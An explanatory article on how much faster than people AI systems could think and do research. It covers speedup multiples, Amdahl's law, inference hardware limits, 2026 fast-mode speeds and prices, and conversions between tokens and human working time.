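# How much faster than people AI could think and do research, and why the gains would be uneven

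## What a speedup multiple measures

A speedup multiple is the time a task takes by one method divided by the time it takes by another. If a clerk needs six hours to do a set of accounts and a program needs two, the speedup is 3. Researchers use such multiples to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with human workers and to estimate how much AI could speed up research, including research on AI itself. Writers apply them to different things: the rate at which a system produces text, the combined output of thousands of copies, the help a research team gets from its tools, or the pace at which the technology improves. The same system can have a multiple in the hundreds on one of these measures and below two on another.

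### How a language model produces its work

Most of the AI systems discussed here are large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text they are given. They read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word.

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers, which are stages of calculation that each work on the output of the stage before. A pass normally produces one new token, which the program adds to the text before running the next pass. Hardware determines how long each pass takes, but an answer of a thousand tokens still needs about a thousand passes in a row.

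A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out, token by token, before or between its actions. Each pass through the model produces part of an intermediate result, and later passes can build on the text so far. A hard problem may need many thousands of tokens of reasoning before a one-line answer, and the user has to wait while the model generates them all.

An instance is one running copy of a model, working on its own task. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many instances as its computers can hold, all with the same skills. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on how to track AI's growing part in AI research and development (R&D), describes automated researchers as numerous copies working in parallel around the clock, for as long as there is computing power (compute) to run them.

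### From tokens to hours

The time that one instance takes for a task has two parts:

time for a task = tokens needed ÷ tokens per second + time spent waiting on tools, experiments and people

Suppose a programming task needs 60,000 tokens and the system writes 100 tokens per second, so the writing takes ten minutes. The instance also waits fifty minutes for test programs to run and for a colleague to approve the result, so the whole task takes an hour. Doubling the hardware's speed would cut the total to only 55 minutes, as would a model that reached the same result in half the tokens, because neither change shortens the waiting. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), an essay by the writer Gwern, lists options of both kinds, including terser reasoning, vocabularies that pack more text into each token, and chips built for a single model. The essay adds that no law of nature limits machines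 to the pace of human thought.

Extra instances speed up a task only if it splits into independent parts. Ten instances could then each write 6,000 of the 60,000 tokens and finish in one minute. But if each part depends on the previous one, the writing takes ten minutes however many instances the company starts. When several instances share the work, "tokens needed" therefore means the longest sequence of tokens that must be written in order, not the total.

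A task can thus speed up by a different factor from the thinking that goes into it. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a set of projections of how AI might accelerate its own development, defines a "superhuman coder" partly by its ability to complete tasks 30 times faster than a company's best programmer. This does not require the system to write or "think" at 30 times human speed.

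For a job with many steps, the standard tool is Amdahl's law. The computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward the argument in 1967, about the gain from adding processors to a computer, and it applies equally to a research project. Let the job originally take one unit of time. A share w of it, the waiting share, is time that faster thinking cannot shorten. The rest, 1 − w, goes s times faster and so takes (1 − w)/s. The new duration is the sum of the two, and the speedup is the old duration divided by the new one:

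speedup = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If waiting takes up 10% of a job's original time and everything else runs 100 times faster, the whole job runs about 9 times faster. Waiting then takes up more than nine tenths of the remaining time. Even with much faster thinking, the speedup can't exceed 1/w, where w is the original waiting share, so the limit here is 10. Halving the waiting share to 5% would raise the speedup to about 17.

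The law assumes a fixed job whose parts follow one another without overlap, which is not quite how real laboratories work. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a company whose processors run one team's experiment while another team writes code, so a delay to one project need not leave the laboratory idle. Researchers with cheap, fast programming labour could also choose experiments that involve less waiting. The share of time spent waiting depends partly on how people organise the work, so a figure taken from the old way of working may not apply to the new one.

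### Four quantities under one name

Serial speed is how fast one AI instance gets through steps that must follow one another, compared with one person. Throughput is the total work all instances do in a given time, often stated in human work-years. The labour multiple is how many times faster human researchers would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do with it. The progress multiple is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI's help in research.

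These measures can differ widely. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers and runs 5,000 instances of a model. On tasks within its ability, each instance works 20 times as fast as a person, so its serial speed is 20. Together, the instances do as much of that work as 100,000 people, or 1,000 times what the staff could do.

Each researcher used to spend 24 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks that the model can do, such as programming and searching the literature, and the other 16 hours choosing experiments, arguing about results and checking. With the model's help, the 24 hours shrink to 1.2, so a former week's work takes 17.2 hours. The labour multiple is 40 ÷ 17.2, or about 2.3. The enormous throughput makes little difference here, because even if the instances finished their part instantly, the 16 hours would remain and the multiple would be only 2.5.

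Suppose a typical project in this laboratory took ten weeks, five of them human work and five waiting for experiments to run on the company's computers. The laboratory has no more experiment compute (computing power for testing research ideas, not for running the AI researchers) than before. The work that took people five weeks now takes a little over two, but the experiments still take five, so the project takes just over seven weeks instead of ten. If all improvement in the laboratory's models comes from such projects, the progress multiple is about 1.4.

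| Quantity | What it compares | Score of the invented laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Serial speed | One instance with one person, on tasks the model can do | 20 |
| Throughput | All instances with the whole staff, on tasks the model can do | 1,000 |
| Labour multiple | The researchers with AI and the same researchers without it | 2.3 |
| Progress multiple | Improvement of AI with and without AI's help in research | 1.4 |

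All four figures describe the same AI in the same week.

The labour multiple is the easiest of the four to misstate, because people use the phrase "productivity uplift" for several related measures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), an essay about a claim that the AI company Anthropic made for one of its models, calls the labour multiple "serial labor acceleration". The essay defines it as the value of X at which a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up in return for employees who do everything X times faster, including meetings and thinking.

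Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, uses nearly the same definition. Kwa contrasts it with a parallel version, in which AI is as useful as having X times as many researchers. Redwood considers a parallel multiple of X much less useful than a serial one of the same size. This seems right for the invented laboratory, where another 200 researchers could take up more projects but could not finish an investigation sooner if each step depended on the last. They would also spend part of their week keeping one another informed.

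A manager might instead ask how long last week's work would have taken without AI. The answer is likely to be higher, although the question sounds the same. METR (2026), in a survey on the use of AI at work, separates gains in speed from gains in value and explains why speed gains tend to be larger. Because AI works quickly, people take on extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth the effort. If a researcher has an AI instance build a display of the project's schedule that would have taken two weeks by hand, those two weeks count towards the speed gain, even though nobody would have spent them. Measuring speed can also understate the value gained, because it misses cases where AI makes more valuable work possible. METR regards value as closer to what matters for AI research, but concedes that respondents find it harder to judge.

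The share of work that AI does is even weaker evidence of a speedup. A company does not necessarily work ten times faster when a model writes 90% of its code, because people still have to tell the model what to write and check the results, and the remaining tenth may be the part that always took longest.

The progress multiple depends on what counts as progress. AI models improve because researchers find better methods and because companies train them with more computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency doubles, which people in the field call a compute multiplier of 2. Kokotajlo and Lifland count only better methods.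 Their progress multiplier is the number of weeks of work on methods without AI that would produce as much progress as one week with it, with training compute held roughly constant. Redwood's figure for overall AI progress is lower because it also includes the contribution of larger training runs, which AI researchers do not speed up. If half of the invented laboratory's improvement came from buying more chips at an unchanged pace, its multiple would fall from 1.4 to 1.2.

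In either version, the labour multiple is normally higher than the progress multiple, because research needs experiments as well as labour. Redwood reasons that research would go X times faster if employees worked X times faster and also had X times as much compute for experiments, so speeding up labour alone must speed up research by less than X. Cunningham and colleagues add that the capabilities being measured may be narrow. AI systems could get rapidly better at tests of AI research without getting better at the broader range of tasks that the economy values, and a progress multiple based on those tests would then be a poor guide to progress on the other tasks.

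### Why a fast system is not a sped-up person

All these multiples compare a machine with a person, which suggests a machine that thinks like a person, only faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a speed superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* describes it as having the abilities of an ordinary human mind but working far faster. A quality superintelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom's collective superintelligence, which corresponds loosely to throughput, consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, notes that such a collective is especially good at work that divides into parallel parts, and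 that the outside world would seem very slow to a speed superintelligence. For a mind a hundred times faster than ours, a one-day experiment would feel like more than three months of waiting, and by Amdahl's law that wait would limit how much its faster thinking sped up the research.

The definition of speed superintelligence assumes that the system can do everything a typical person can. Speeding up a person would speed up everything they do by the same factor, including noticing that a plan has gone wrong, so a single number would describe the result. No single number describes a system that programs better than most professionals but chooses experiments worse than a student. A model can't complete a task beyond its ability however many tokens it generates, and generating them faster only makes it fail sooner. A person then has to step in, and the hours they spend are added to the waiting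 time in the formula.

Speed can make up for some lack of quality. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* gives two examples. In financial trading, a trader who is faster by a nanosecond may win most of the trades. Running ten instances of a model on one problem and keeping the best attempt can also match a much larger model, according to the essay. But this second method requires a way to recognise the best attempt, and for many kinds of work none exists.

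Researchers use the term jaggedness for this unevenness, in which a system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Gans models its economics in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) and, according to *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Gans describes models that answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a nearly identical one, so users have trouble predicting where the failures lie. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) pictures AI competence as an irregular surface whose height changes with model size, the compute used, task complexity and how the user specifies the task.

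An average score is a poor measure of such a system. Suppose a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, and a model gets 19 of them right 99% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. Its average is about 95%, but if the steps succeed or fail independently, it completes the job in only 8% of attempts. A model with the same average on every step would complete it in about 33%. The easiest remedy is often to give the one bad step to a person, whose pace then limits the job. Jaggedness therefore affects speed by increasing the waiting share.

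The amount of waiting also depends on the field. In a self-contained domain, work can be done and checked inside a computer, without waiting on the outside world. Formal mathematical proof is self-contained because a program can verify each step, but a drug trial still has to wait just as long for patients to respond.

Many tests of AI use self-contained tasks. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It is not a speedup, because it records how long the task takes a person, not the model. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that the tasks behind it, like those of most AI benchmarks, are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike much human work. Beyond such tasks, the pace depends partly on people and organisations. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that people and institutions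 may respond to advanced AI no faster than they do now, even if AI research accelerates.

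## How fast a single model can run

People have long argued that AI could think millions of times faster than humans. Neurons typically fire 1 to 100 times a second, while a modern processor's clock, which times its smallest steps, ticks about a billion times a second, or at least ten million times as often. If that ratio measured the relative speed of step-by-step thinking, an AI system could do a year's thinking in about three seconds.

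### Clock rates and forward passes

The AI researcher Ege Erdil rejects this comparison in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) because no useful work fits into one tick. His example is Nvidia's A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind that runs most AI models. Fetching data from the A100's fastest cache takes about 30 ticks, and fetching it from the next fastest takes 200 to 350. Language models spend most of their time on matrix multiplications, in which a layer multiplies its inputs by a large table of weights, the values the model learned in training. The A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication, and about 100 microseconds for one large enough to keep the chip busy.

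A typical model of the time had about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that had to follow one another. Erdil's estimate for one forward pass was therefore

100 microseconds × 200 multiplications = 20 milliseconds

which gives 50 tokens per second. The GPU can work on many requests during those 20 milliseconds, but no single instance can start its next token before it has finished the last.

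Erdil also compared total computing capacity. By a common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, about as many as Nvidia's H100 GPU. Producing one token took a model between 10^11 and 10^12 operations, so a computer with the brain's capacity could have produced 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. Erdil concluded that models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, and that total operations were a better measure than clock speed. However, total operations measure throughput rather than serial speed.

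One commenter on the post noted that the objection applies to neurons too, since a single firing is not a useful piece of thinking either. The old ratio therefore compares two intervals that are both too short for any useful thinking to happen.

An engineer who works on AI chips argued that special hardware could still come close to the old figure. A chip with a separate multiplier for each of a model's 175 billion weights could run about a million times faster than the brain, but it would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. Erdil replied that a chip with a multiplier for each of 10^15 connections would cover about 2 square kilometres. Because signals can't cross it faster than light, its clock would be limited to about 300 kilohertz, only 300 times the rate the engineer attributed to the brain. The engineer answered that designers would use many smaller chips with optical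 links, but conceded that nobody would build such a machine, because slower, shared hardware earns more from the same silicon.

The commenters also disagreed about whether AI is always faster on harder tasks. One claimed that AI has done every task it could do far faster than people. Erdil replied that the advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. Computers multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people, but language models wrote text only about 20 times faster than a quick typist, and GPT-4 was slower per token than the weaker GPT-3.5. His counterexample was chess in 1997, when programs on home computers could match the best players only if the programs had far more time. Another commenter doubted this, since people also play better with more time and a home computer of 1997 might have run out of memory first. A third proposed comparing speeds only on tasks that both people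 and AI can do. This commenter estimated that language models were 10 to 100 times faster on those tasks, but expected the lead to shrink or reverse if future systems had to search extensively for answers.

### What limits one pass

Erdil's 20 milliseconds assumes that each multiplication runs on one well-used chip. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had already asked how much faster a pass could go if many chips shared the work. Steinhardt (2022), in *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, begins with a toy model of 16 layers, each a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, on a single A100. The weights take up about half a gigabyte. To produce one token for one user, the GPU has three jobs:

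- It receives the input from outside, about 8 kilobytes, which takes 0.02 microseconds.
- It reads all the weights from memory, which takes about 330 microseconds.
- It does the arithmetic, which takes 1.6 microseconds.

The arithmetic units work half a percent of the time and otherwise wait for weights to arrive from memory, so a chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read its memory, often matters more than its advertised computing power.

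Operators reduce this waste by batching, which means running many users' requests through the model together. Once the chip has fetched a weight, it can use it for every request in the batch. With 256 requests, reading from memory takes 350 microseconds and the arithmetic about 400, so each user waits about a fifth longer and the GPU produces about 200 times as many tokens. Larger batches would not raise total output in this example. With 512 requests, the arithmetic would take about 800 microseconds, so each user would wait twice as long as with 256.

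Sharing a chip among users slows it more when their conversations are long. In the attention step of each layer, the model compares the current token with all the earlier ones, using results stored for that conversation. Users can't share these results, so each extra user adds to what the chip must read. Steinhardt calls attention the main exception to the rule that batching makes good use of a chip.

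Several chips can split the weights. Steinhardt cuts each table into four tiles and gives one to each of four GPUs. The time per layer falls from 25 microseconds to about 6, because each chip reads a quarter of the weights and does a quarter of the arithmetic. The chips must also exchange partial results, which takes about 5 microseconds per layer but can overlap with the other work.

Adding layers slows a pass, because each layer needs the output of the one before. Making layers wider need not slow it, because more chips can share the work. Chinchilla, a large 2022 model, needs 160 matrix multiplications in a row. Steinhardt estimates that each would take 4 to 5 microseconds on a well-designed A100 cluster, so the whole pass would take about 0.7 milliseconds. That would give about 1,400 tokens per second, 28 times Erdil's figure.

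Most of the gap comes from the number of chips. Steinhardt spreads each multiplication over 512 to 2,048 GPUs, so each chip's share takes less than 100 microseconds. Erdil's own minimum of 4.5 microseconds per step also implies that higher speeds are possible, since 200 such steps take 0.9 milliseconds. Fifty tokens per second was thus a fair description of economical service on the hardware of early 2024, but that hardware could run faster.

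### Trading instances for speed

An operator can make each instance faster still by using the chips less efficiently. Steinhardt's tiling rule gives the exchange rate. Let each chip hold a tile of m × m weights and process a batch of b requests. For each multiplication, it must

- do 2m²b arithmetic operations,
- read and write 2m² + 4mb bytes of memory, and
- exchange 4mb bytes with other chips.

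Each multiplication takes as long as the slowest of three jobs, which are arithmetic, memory traffic and network traffic. The most efficient arrangement uses the smallest tile size m and batch size b for which the arithmetic still takes as long as the slower of the other two. Dividing both m and b by k cuts the arithmetic per chip by a factor of k³, but cuts the memory and network traffic by only k². Traffic then limits the speed, so each multiplication takes 1/k² as long, and the arithmetic units are busy for only 1/k of that time.

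Smaller tiles mean that the model needs k² times as many chips, and each batch now holds 1/k as many requests. A fixed stock of chips can therefore run only 1/k³ as many instances, each k² times as fast:

total output = (1/k³) × k² = 1/k of the original

An operator can trade k³ instances of a model for one that runs k² times as fast, but total output falls by a factor of k. With k = 3, 27 instances become one that is nine times as fast. Total output falls to a third, so each token costs three times as much to produce.

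The rule no longer holds once fixed delays become important. A signal takes time to travel between chips and to reach memory, and cutting the work into smaller pieces doesn't shorten that time. Steinhardt puts these delays at 1 to 2 microseconds per multiplication and warns that they may grow as the pieces get smaller.

On the A100 cluster, this happens almost at once. About 1.5 of the 4.5 microseconds are already delay, so the rule can shorten only the other 3. With k = 3, those 3 microseconds shrink to a third of a microsecond, but the whole multiplication still takes about 1.8. The instance runs 2.5 times faster instead of nine, and no value of k could make it more than three times faster. The operator would also need nine times as many linked chips, or between about 4,600 and 18,000. The rule is more useful to an operator who starts from ordinary service, where each instance runs on a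 few chips with large batches, because fixed delays are then a small part of each step.

### Methods and chips that save time

Speculative decoding gets more than one token from each pass of the large model. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. It can do this because it already has the proposed text in front of it and need not wait for each token in turn. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. With the standard acceptance rule, the result is statistically the same as text that the large model writes alone. If it accepts each guess with a probability of 0.8, four guesses yield on average

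1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens per pass

The gain is somewhat smaller in practice, because the small model also takes time. The method works best with small batches, when the large model's arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

Sparse models use only some of their weights for each token. They are usually built as a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small selector picks a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion per token, so a pass needs about one-eighteenth as much arithmetic as in a dense model of the same size. It also reads less from memory, although this advantage shrinks in large batches because different users' tokens use different experts. The brain's connections are sparse too, but in an irregular pattern. One of Erdil's commenters noted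 that GPUs gain little from irregular sparsity because they work best on regular blocks of numbers.

Other designers keep the weights on the processor itself. The chip company Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer. According to *28th August 2024* (Willison, 2024), it is 57 times as large as an H100 and has 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip. Cerebras was then offering 1,800 tokens per second on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and 450 on the 70-billion-weight version. At two bytes per weight, the larger version needs 140 gigabytes, and so at least four wafers. By 2025, a Cerebras system was running a 70-billion-weight Llama at 1,500 tokens per second, according to *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*.

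The start-up Taalas went further and built the weights of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, into the circuits of a chip, the HC1. In its own tests, with about a thousand tokens of input and a thousand of output, Taalas reports over 17,000 tokens per second for each user, or about 59 microseconds per token. An A100 that had to read the model's 16 gigabytes of weights for every token would need about 8 milliseconds per token, well over a hundred times as long.

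The Taalas HC1 trades flexibility for this speed. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) notes that the chip can run only the model built into it, although users can change the length of text it handles and add small sets of extra weights. That model, Llama 3.1 8B, dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1 spread over several such chips.

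### Speeds and prices in 2026

The best-known models run much more slowly than these demonstrations. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), a Cerebras announcement, describes a service on the company's hardware that runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second. Er uses measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis to put this at 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5 times that of Claude Opus 4.8 in its fast mode, which implies about 68 tokens per second for Fable 5 and 150 for Opus 4.8. The 750 figure is Cerebras's own maximum, and only selected customers could use the service at launch.

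A fast mode runs the same model at a higher speed for a higher price. OpenAI's fast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed and costs $60 per million output tokens, according to *Fast mode for API Customers*. OpenAI guarantees large customers more than 80 tokens per second. GPT-6 Astra, a more capable OpenAI model, ran at a median of 84 tokens per second in fast mode shortly after its release, according to Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*, which reports speeds on live traffic through Vercel's gateway.

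| Model and service | Output tokens per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, standard | About 68 | Implied by Er |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast mode | 84 | Median on live traffic, Vercel |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | About 150 | Implied by Er |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 | Supplier's figure, Er |
| Llama, 70 billion weights, on Cerebras (2025) | 1,500 | *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* |
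| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas HC1 | Over 17,000 | Maker's own test, Taalas |

Extra speed became much cheaper during 2026. In February, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that offered 2.5 times the speed at six times the normal price, or $150 per million output tokens instead of $25 (Willison, 2026, *7th February 2026*). By the time of Opus 4.8, fast mode cost twice the standard price, according to WaveSpeedAI's *Opus 4.8 1M fast API*. *Fast mode*, Anthropic's guide for users of its programming tool, lists $40 per million output tokens for the newer Opus 5.5 and $80 for Fable 5.2, for up to 2.5 times the speed.

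OpenAI also charges double for fast mode on its most capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices per million output tokens of $50 at standard speed, $100 in fast mode, and $25 for customers who accept slower processing. Fast mode has been a worse deal in Codex, the company's programming tool. According to OpenAI's *Speed*, it is 1.5 times as fast there but uses 2 to 2.5 times as many credits, depending on the model.

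These prices allow a rough check on the tiling rule. A 2.5-fold speedup means k² = 2.5, so k is about 1.6 and each token should cost about 1.6 times as much to produce. A price of twice the standard rate is not far above that, but February's price of six times the standard rate was. Prices also depend on demand and on what rivals charge, so they can't confirm the rule, but the comparison suggests that moderate speedups need not be very expensive.

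Faster output also doesn't shorten the time a model takes to process the user's text before it starts writing. Anthropic's developer guide *Fast mode* says that the gain is in output speed, not in the time to the first token. Suppose a call to a model takes one second to start and then produces 200 tokens at 60 per second. Raising the output speed 2.5 times shortens the call from 4.3 seconds to 2.3, which makes it only about 1.9 times faster.

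### How the earlier estimates have fared

Erdil's figure of 50 tokens per second remained a fair description of standard service. More than two years later, Fable 5 ran at about 68 tokens per second on newer chips. But within months the figure was too low as an estimate of what customers could buy, because Cerebras offered 450 tokens per second on a model with 70 billion weights. The fastest service for GPT-5.6 Sol is 15 times Erdil's figure, but only about half the 1,400 tokens per second that Steinhardt calculated for Chinchilla on A100s.

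The later figures are also relevant to the dispute about harder tasks. The leading models of 2026 can do far more than GPT-4 could, yet they write faster than the 50 tokens per second that Erdil calculated for models of GPT-4's time, because chips and methods improved as well. At any one time, however, Erdil's trade-off between ability and speed remains. The 17,000 tokens per second come from a small, dated model, and OpenAI sells its very fast Codex-Spark as a less capable model, according to an earlier edition of OpenAI's *Speed*. Token rates also don't measure the delay that the third commenter expected, since a model that reasons at length before answering can write quickly and still take a long time.

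Cerebras and Gimlet Labs aim to offer a faster service, running at up to 3,000 tokens per second, according to Asianet Newsable's *Cerebras Teams Up With Gimlet Labs For AI Inference Cloud*. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* suggests that a programming task that took a Cerebras system 1.5 seconds might one day take 10 milliseconds. That guess depends on combining many separate improvements, such as merging several layers into one wide layer so that fewer steps have to run in sequence. Nobody has yet shown that a leading model would keep its abilities after all these changes.

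## Converting tokens into human working time

A language model that writes 100 tokens per second may be 75 times as fast as a person or only a third as fast, depending on how the two are compared. Some writers compare rates, dividing the words a model produces per minute by the words a person thinks or speaks per minute. Others divide the time a person needs for a task by the time the model needs for it. Both calculations use the model's token rate, but the second also depends on how many tokens the model uses to finish the task.

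### Words per minute

At three quarters of a word per token, 100 tokens per second is 4,500 words per minute. The speed of human thought is harder to establish, because thoughts don't come in countable words. In a 2023 forecast, Steinhardt set it at 380 words per minute, using Korba's research on the speed of thought. People seem to think in flashes of words, and the 380 counts only those flashes. Written out as full sentences, the same thoughts would come to about 4,200 words per minute. Steinhardt preferred the lower figure, which is close to how fast people read (about 300 words per minute) and how fast they can follow sped-up speech (about 400).

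Ordinary speech is slower, at about 150 words per minute. To estimate how fast AI could do science, a participant in an online forum used a rate equal to one word per second but cited no measurement for it.

| Human rate | Words per minute | Equivalent tokens per hour | Speed of a model at 100 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum estimate | 60 | 4,800 | 75 times human |
| Ordinary speech | 150 | 12,000 | 30 times |
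| Thought, in flashes of words | 380 | 30,400 | 12 times |
| Thought, as full sentences | 4,200 | 336,000 | About the same |

The conversion from tokens to words adds a smaller uncertainty. Steinhardt suspected that a word takes closer to one and a half or two tokens. At two tokens per word, the multiple of 12 would fall to 8.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measured human speed in bits instead of words. One bit is the information in the answer to a question that is equally likely to be answered yes or no. They worked out how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task.

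An expert typist writes 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which puts the typist's rate at 10 bits per second. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded need about 5.5 seconds to memorise one of some 2^65 arrangements, which is about 12 bits per second. The rates in the survey range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is only a typical order of magnitude. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) found a smaller capacity, 3 to 4 bits per second, for the mental processes that select and prioritise information.

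*Ultra Instinct*, an essay on AI systems that react quickly, equates 10 bits per second with one token per second. This is correct for a vocabulary of 1,024 equally likely tokens, since 2^10 = 1,024, and it would make a model that writes 100 tokens per second 100 times as fast as a person. But the tokens in real text are far from equally likely. The typist's 10 bits per second correspond to 120 words per minute, or about 2.7 tokens per second, so the model would be only about 38 times as fast. The typing figure also doesn't independently confirm any rate of thought, because it is a word count converted into bits.

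Bits per second is also a poor measure of how long a hard problem takes. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains it as the uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can remove each second. Most of a model's chain of thought and most of a person's deliberation never appear in the outcome. Suppose a model spends 100 seconds writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning to choose between 16 equally likely answers. Its choice delivers only four bits, so its rate is far below the typist's, but it is still much faster than a person who needs an hour to choose.

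People are still quicker to respond. *Ultra Instinct* puts the delay before a large model's first token at about half a second, while people in conversation respond to each other 5 to 10 times per second.

### Nights and weekends

A person also stops working. The forum estimate allows for six hours of intensive work a day, five days a week. A model can run for all 168 hours of the week, so it gains another factor of 168 ÷ 30, or 5.6. The estimate thus reaches a speedup of 1,000 from only 240 tokens per second:

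240 tokens per second × 0.75 words per token = 180 words per second

180 ÷ 1 word per second × 5.6 ≈ 1,000

If people think at 380 words per minute instead of 60, the same token rate gives a speedup of about 160 times, which is five sixths lower.

The rest factor is less uncertain than the rate of thought, but it applies only to calendar time, not working time. A one-hour job that starts at ten in the morning gains nothing from it. A 30-hour job, which would take a person a week, gains the full factor of 5.6 if the model can work through the night unsupervised. If a person has to check the results every few hours, the model sits idle from evening until morning. Assuming a 40-hour working week instead of a 30-hour one would reduce the factor to 4.2.

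### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

Steinhardt's median forecast was that models in 2030 would process words 5 times as fast as people, with a 50% chance that the true figure would be between 0.5 and 20 times. In early April 2023, GPT-4 wrote about 370 words per minute, almost exactly the assumed speed of human thought. Steinhardt expected larger models to reduce speeds and better hardware and software to increase them. He thought speeds much above 5 times the human rate would bring little practical benefit.

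The forecast assumed that operators would maximize the total output of their chips. Under the tiling rule with k = 5, an operator could instead cut total output to a fifth and raise the speed 25-fold, to 125 times human speed.

Speeds in 2026 were already above the median. The standard service for Claude Fable 5 produced about 68 tokens per second, 8 times Steinhardt's human rate, and the fastest service for GPT-5.6 Sol ran at nearly 90 times the human rate. The standard service is the fairer comparison, and its speed was well inside the range. Speeds could still fall by 2030 if models get larger.

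Steinhardt also expected a limit on how long models could work alone, and roughly guessed that they would need a reset or a correction after several human days' worth of work. If a model worked at 5 times human speed, a person would have to step in every few hours, so the model would lose much of its advantage at night.

### Time per finished task

Steinhardt warned that words per minute don't compare like with like. Models are wordy, so each of their words does less work than a word of human thought. On the other hand, some of their output is finished code, which people write far more slowly than they think. A comparison of finished tasks takes care of both problems. Leaving aside any waiting for tools, experiments or people,

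multiple of human speed = human time × tokens per second ÷ tokens needed

At 100 tokens per second, a model writes 360,000 tokens in an hour. If it needs 50,000 tokens for a task that takes a person one hour, it finishes in a little over eight minutes and is about 7 times as fast as the person. If it needs a million tokens for the same task, it takes nearly three hours and works at about a third of the person's speed.

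The comparison of rates therefore implicitly assumes that the model's chain of thought for a task is as long as the person's, measured in tokens. A person who thinks at 380 words per minute gets through about 30,000 tokens' worth of thought in an hour, so the multiple of 12 is correct only if the model also finishes the person's one-hour task in about 30,000 tokens. The model would have to finish in 4,800 tokens for the multiple of 75 to be correct.

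Measured speeds are closer to the lower multiples. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents (models that work in repeated steps with tools) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write code in one go and need to look up fewer things. Many agents also write code much faster than people. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with the supplier and the setup. If "several" means 3 to 10, an agent writing 100 tokens per second uses at most 36,000 to 120,000 output tokens to do an hour of human work.

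The human times in this comparison make the agents look somewhat faster than they are. METR hired skilled professionals who were new to each project, and thinks they probably took longer than people who already knew the work would have. The comparison also leaves out every task that an agent failed.

### How many tokens a task needs

Published token counts can mislead because most of them include input. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how leading models perform when allowed many more tokens than usual. One of its tests was TerminalBench, in which an agent carries out tasks by typing commands to a computer. The study estimates that an attempt uses up to about 7.3 million tokens within a 3.3-hour time limit. Writing that many tokens at 100 per second would take 20 hours.

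An agent normally sends the model its earlier text again at each step, and the token count includes this text every time. A model can process many input tokens at once, so it reads much faster than it writes. The formula should therefore include only output tokens.

Token budgets have nevertheless grown a lot. According to Steinhardt, models in 2023 got stuck after a few thousand tokens of reasoning. Testers first allowed 100,000 tokens per problem on FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, and later allowed a million. McFadyen and colleagues allowed ten million.

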